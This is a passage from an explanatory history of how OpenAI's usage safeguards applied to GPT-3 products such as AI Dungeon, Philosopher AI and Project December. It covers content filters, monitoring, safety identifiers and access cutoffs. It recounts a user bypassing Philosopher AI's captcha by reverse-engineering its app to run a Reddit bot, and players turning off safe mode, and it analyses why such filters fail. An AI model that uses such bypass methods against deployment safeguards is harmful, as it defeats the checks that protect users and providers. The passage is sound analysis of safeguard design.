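The September text also defined open-ended applications, the kind of product that worried OpenAI most, as those that allowed "frictionless generation of large amounts of customizable text via arbitrary prompts". Dragon came close to this definition because players could write about anything for as long as they liked, although they had to write one turn at a time and GPT-2 answered the first turn of a custom prompt.

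OpenAI listed seven constraints that could make products of this kind safer, but did not say how many a developer needed. Dragon had most of them to at least some degree.

| Constraint | What Dragon had before April 2021 | Effect on a player set on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| A human in the loop | Players read each reply and could edit, undo, retry or flag it | None, since the player was the human |
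| Limits on who has access | A subscription, with a free first week | Little, since anyone could subscribe |
| Post-processing | Latitude trimmed unfinished sentences | None |
| Content filtering | Disabled tokens and an adjustable safe mode | Some, but players could turn safe mode off |
| Length limits | About 1,000 tokens of input per turn, and short replies | Little, since players could take more turns |
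| Active monitoring | A button for flagging replies, but no known routine checks by Latitude | Little |
| Limits on topic | Fine-tuning on adventures, which favoured fiction | Little, since custom prompts could be about anything |

The safe mode had three settings. According to Mitchell, "strict" limited explicit content in both the player's text and the reply, "moderate" allowed more, and "off" presumably removed the limits. The settings helped players avoid explicit content but did not stop anyone who wanted it.

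Keeping a human in the loop has the same weakness. It works well when a shop assistant checks a drafted reply before a customer sees it, because the assistant has no reason to approve a bad one. In a game, the player who asks for the text also decides whether it is acceptable.

Strict topic limits would have constrained Dragon's players much more, but would also have removed the main reason to play. Walton defended players' freedom of topic in an interview for Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*. He said the makers of an ordinary game start with nothing and program each possibility, whereas the makers of an AI game start with everything possible and have to work out how to add constraints. In February 2021, he said Latitude wanted to help players avoid content they disliked and did not intend to police their stories.

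OpenAI later lost confidence in one of the seven, its cap on the length of outputs. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI explained that it had set the cap because it expected people to use GPT-3 for long, misleading articles. When it let a few customers generate longer text, it found that the cap had made little difference to how often people broke the rules. It had also stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3, often in ways it had not expected or had not expected to be common, such as promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

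### One user among many

The Philosopher AI case, which came to light less than three weeks after OpenAI published the seven constraints, was a much clearer example of using a customer's product for indirect access to GPT-3 than anything AI Dungeon players are known to have done. Philosopher AI, an app by Murat Ayfer, used GPT-3 to write short essays in answer to users' questions. For more than a week, an account called thegentlemetre posted the app's output as comments on AskReddit, a forum with over 30 million users, about once a minute.

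Most of the GPT-3 bot's Reddit comments were harmless, but some promoted conspiracy theories. In a thread asking formerly suicidal people for advice, the bot wrote that its parents and teachers had kept it alive, and the comment drew heartfelt answers and 157 upvotes, according to The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020).

Ayfer had two of the seven constraints in place. The app used a captcha, a test meant to keep out automated programs, and it capped its answers at six paragraphs. Ayfer told Gizmodo that the user had reverse-engineered the iPhone app to skip the captcha. The cap did not stop the bot either, but it helped identify the bot, because other Reddit users noticed that its comments tended to be six paragraphs long.

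Philip Winston, a writer, first suspected a bot because the comments appeared so quickly and resembled other GPT-3 text. Ayfer then confirmed their source and closed the gap that the bot had used. Neither report mentions any action by OpenAI. It presumably received the bot's requests through Ayfer's account, mixed with those of the app's other users. Unless Ayfer's software labelled each user's requests, OpenAI could have seen that the app was busy but not that one person was generating a large share of the traffic.

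In 2025 OpenAI introduced safety identifiers, codes that a developer attaches to requests to show which ones come from the same end user. The developer can make the code by scrambling a username or email address, so OpenAI doesn't need to learn who the person is. If someone breaks the rules, OpenAI can act against that person without cutting off the product's other users. That year it also began to require organization verification for some models, which involves a government-issued identity document from someone at the customer's company. This verifies the developer but doesn't identify the people who use its product.

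Safety identifiers would have made the Reddit bot easier to spot, if Ayfer's app could tell its users apart. They would have helped much less with the people who used Dragon to test GPT-3, because those people took turns at an ordinary pace and did nothing harmful.

### The filter of April 2021

Monitoring had its hardest test in early 2021, when some players of AI Dungeon were found to be generating sexual content involving children. Accounts differ on who raised the matter. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, which draws on WIRED's reporting, reports that OpenAI's moderation of the game uncovered the content. AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude's own account, reports that Latitude noticed stories players had published and approached OpenAI. Both could be true if Latitude found the published stories and OpenAI found others in the traffic.

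Accounts also differ on whether players had broken an existing rule. Utah Business reported that the content violated OpenAI's terms of service, while Latitude recalled that OpenAI changed its content policy to prohibit it. OpenAI's published list of harms in 2020 did not mention sexual content, which gives Latitude's version some support, although OpenAI had said the list was incomplete. In 2022 OpenAI acknowledged, without naming AI Dungeon, that it had been slower to deal with some kinds of misuse where it had no clear policy.

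Latitude agreed with the prohibition but not with how quickly it had to act. By its account, it could either build its own filter in a very short time or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked sex between adults and the fantasy violence that adventure games depend on. It believed OpenAI might shut the game down if it did neither. Latitude built its own filter and switched it on as a test on 26 April without telling players.

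The filter blocked a great deal of innocent text. Utah Business gave the example of a reference to an eight-year-old laptop. In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, one player said that a character could not hug her children goodbye before work. The same player had a story flagged after swearing in a scene about a ballerina with a twisted ankle. Techdirt describes the filter as a blocklist, and these examples suggest it reacted to words with little regard for context.

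Even a much better filter would have flagged mostly innocent passages if prohibited ones were rare. Suppose one passage in 1,000 is prohibited, and a filter catches all of these but also flags 1% of the innocent ones. Out of 1,000 passages, it will flag about eleven, ten of them innocent. The real figures are unknown. False positives were also a privacy problem because Latitude's staff reviewed flagged stories, including private ones. The more innocent stories the filter flagged, the more innocent private writing they read.

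Latitude said that its reviewers stopped reading when a flag turned out to be wrong. If the flag was right, they might also look through the player's other stories. Walton told Vice that people read stories only in "very few cases". Players still had reason to worry, because a security researcher had just published a report on flaws in the game, one of which had exposed the text that players typed. The researcher estimated from that text that about a third of stories were sexually explicit.

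### Was OpenAI right to intervene?

OpenAI had good reason to step in. Its own computers were generating the material, and according to Latitude, players had published some of it for others to read. Sam Altman said that some decisions about content were difficult, "but not this one". OpenAI had also argued that an API let it respond to misuse, and that argument would have looked unconvincing if it had found this content and done nothing.

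Few of the players whom reporters quoted defended the content. The players Vice interviewed accepted that Latitude had to moderate the game but objected to how it did so. One had used the game to work through their experience of childhood sexual abuse. This player thought the filter did little for victims and compared the review of private stories to finding "a hidden camera in the bedroom". Another player, on the game's Discord server, thought almost everyone would accept a ban on sexual content involving minors but expected Latitude to keep extending the restrictions.

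The most serious objection is that some players lost their accounts over passages they had not written. Latitude's first filter could ban players automatically, and Latitude later admitted that it had banned some by mistake. Players then discovered unsafe material in the data Latitude had used for fine-tuning. Latitude removed it and trained a new model, but concluded on further review that OpenAI's base model had also learned from unsafe data. The game therefore kept producing unsafe content. Consistent with this, OpenAI wrote in a 2022 review that it had at first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project and had not filtered toxic material from the training data as aggressively as it might have.

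OpenAI was right to insist that its model stop producing this material, but that did not require bans or human readers. Latitude could have blocked the output and left the player alone, which is roughly its policy today. AI Dungeon now generates several possible replies to each action, so if one fails the filter, the player can receive another. Latitude does not penalize the player, and nobody there reviews the case. It no longer moderates unpublished single-player stories. Latitude might not have managed this approach in April 2021, with a rushed filter and a staff of 20, but it could still have left out the automatic bans.

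If nobody looks at blocked replies under the current policy, Latitude can't tell a player who triggered the filter once by accident from one who tries to bypass it every day. OpenAI's safety identifiers are meant to make that distinction. A company that promises players complete privacy will therefore still disagree with a provider that wants to find repeat offenders.

### Cutting off access, and leaving

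Ending access is the provider's most powerful control, but also the crudest, because it affects every user of a product. OpenAI used it against Project December, a chatbot service by the game designer Jason Rohrer that also ran on GPT-3. In 2021 the San Francisco Chronicle published an article about a man who had used the service to simulate conversations with his dead fiancée. Many new users joined, and OpenAI then cut off the service's access to GPT-3. Mitchell notes that Rohrer moved Project December to a different model, so people could continue using it.

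OpenAI and Latitude reached a compromise. In mid-August 2021, Latitude announced that when a player's text triggered OpenAI's filter, one of Latitude's own models would write the reply. Players could continue, though with slower responses. Latitude also stopped its manual review of stories that month. The arrangement kept GPT-3 from answering requests that OpenAI objected to, but Latitude's models still answered many of them because Latitude's rules were looser than OpenAI's filter.

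The August agreement shows that Latitude was still using OpenAI's models four months after the filter appeared. Latitude left OpenAI some time between then and December 2022, when its new main supplier, the Israeli company AI21, published an account of the switch. The move probably began early in that period, because Latitude first called AI21 just after the launch of AI21's Jurassic-1 model in August 2021. By the time it wrote an undated plan for the months ahead, Latitude had already moved Griffin to the openly released GPT-J and was preparing a new Dragon.

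AI21 Labs' *How Latitude scaled production of their gaming worlds while reducing costs* (2022) says Latitude left OpenAI because of its restrictions on violence, which ruled out much of what happens in an adventure, and the cost of running large models. AI21 was advertising its own service and had an interest in making its rival look rigid. But Latitude complained separately that OpenAI's filters were too strict about violence, and cost had been a concern since Dragon's launch. AI21 first supplied a model with 178 billion parameters, about the size of GPT-3, then moved the game to a cheaper and faster one with 17 billion. AI21's account doesn't mention the dispute of April 2021, which probably also made Latitude less inclined to stay.

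Some players left AI Dungeon before Latitude left OpenAI. Within days of the first announcement about the filter, more than 6,000 people joined the Discord server of NovelAI, a rival that had not yet released a test version. NovelAI used GPT-Neo, another freely available model, so OpenAI had no say in what NovelAI's customers wrote. OpenAI's intervention made it harder to produce prohibited content with GPT-3, which was then much stronger than GPT-Neo, but it also helped create a market for services that promised less supervision.

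Latitude later returned to OpenAI as one of its many customers, but by then it also had other suppliers. AI Dungeon's *AI Versions and Updates* shows that by January 2024 subscribers could choose ChatGPT or one of several openly available models, and that those on the most expensive plans could also choose GPT-4 Turbo from February. Voyage, Latitude's platform for building role-playing games, used Google's Gemini models when it launched in April 2026, according to Outlook Respawn's *Design Your Own World* (2026). A provider that objects to what Latitude's players write can still withdraw its model, but it can no longer threaten to close the game.
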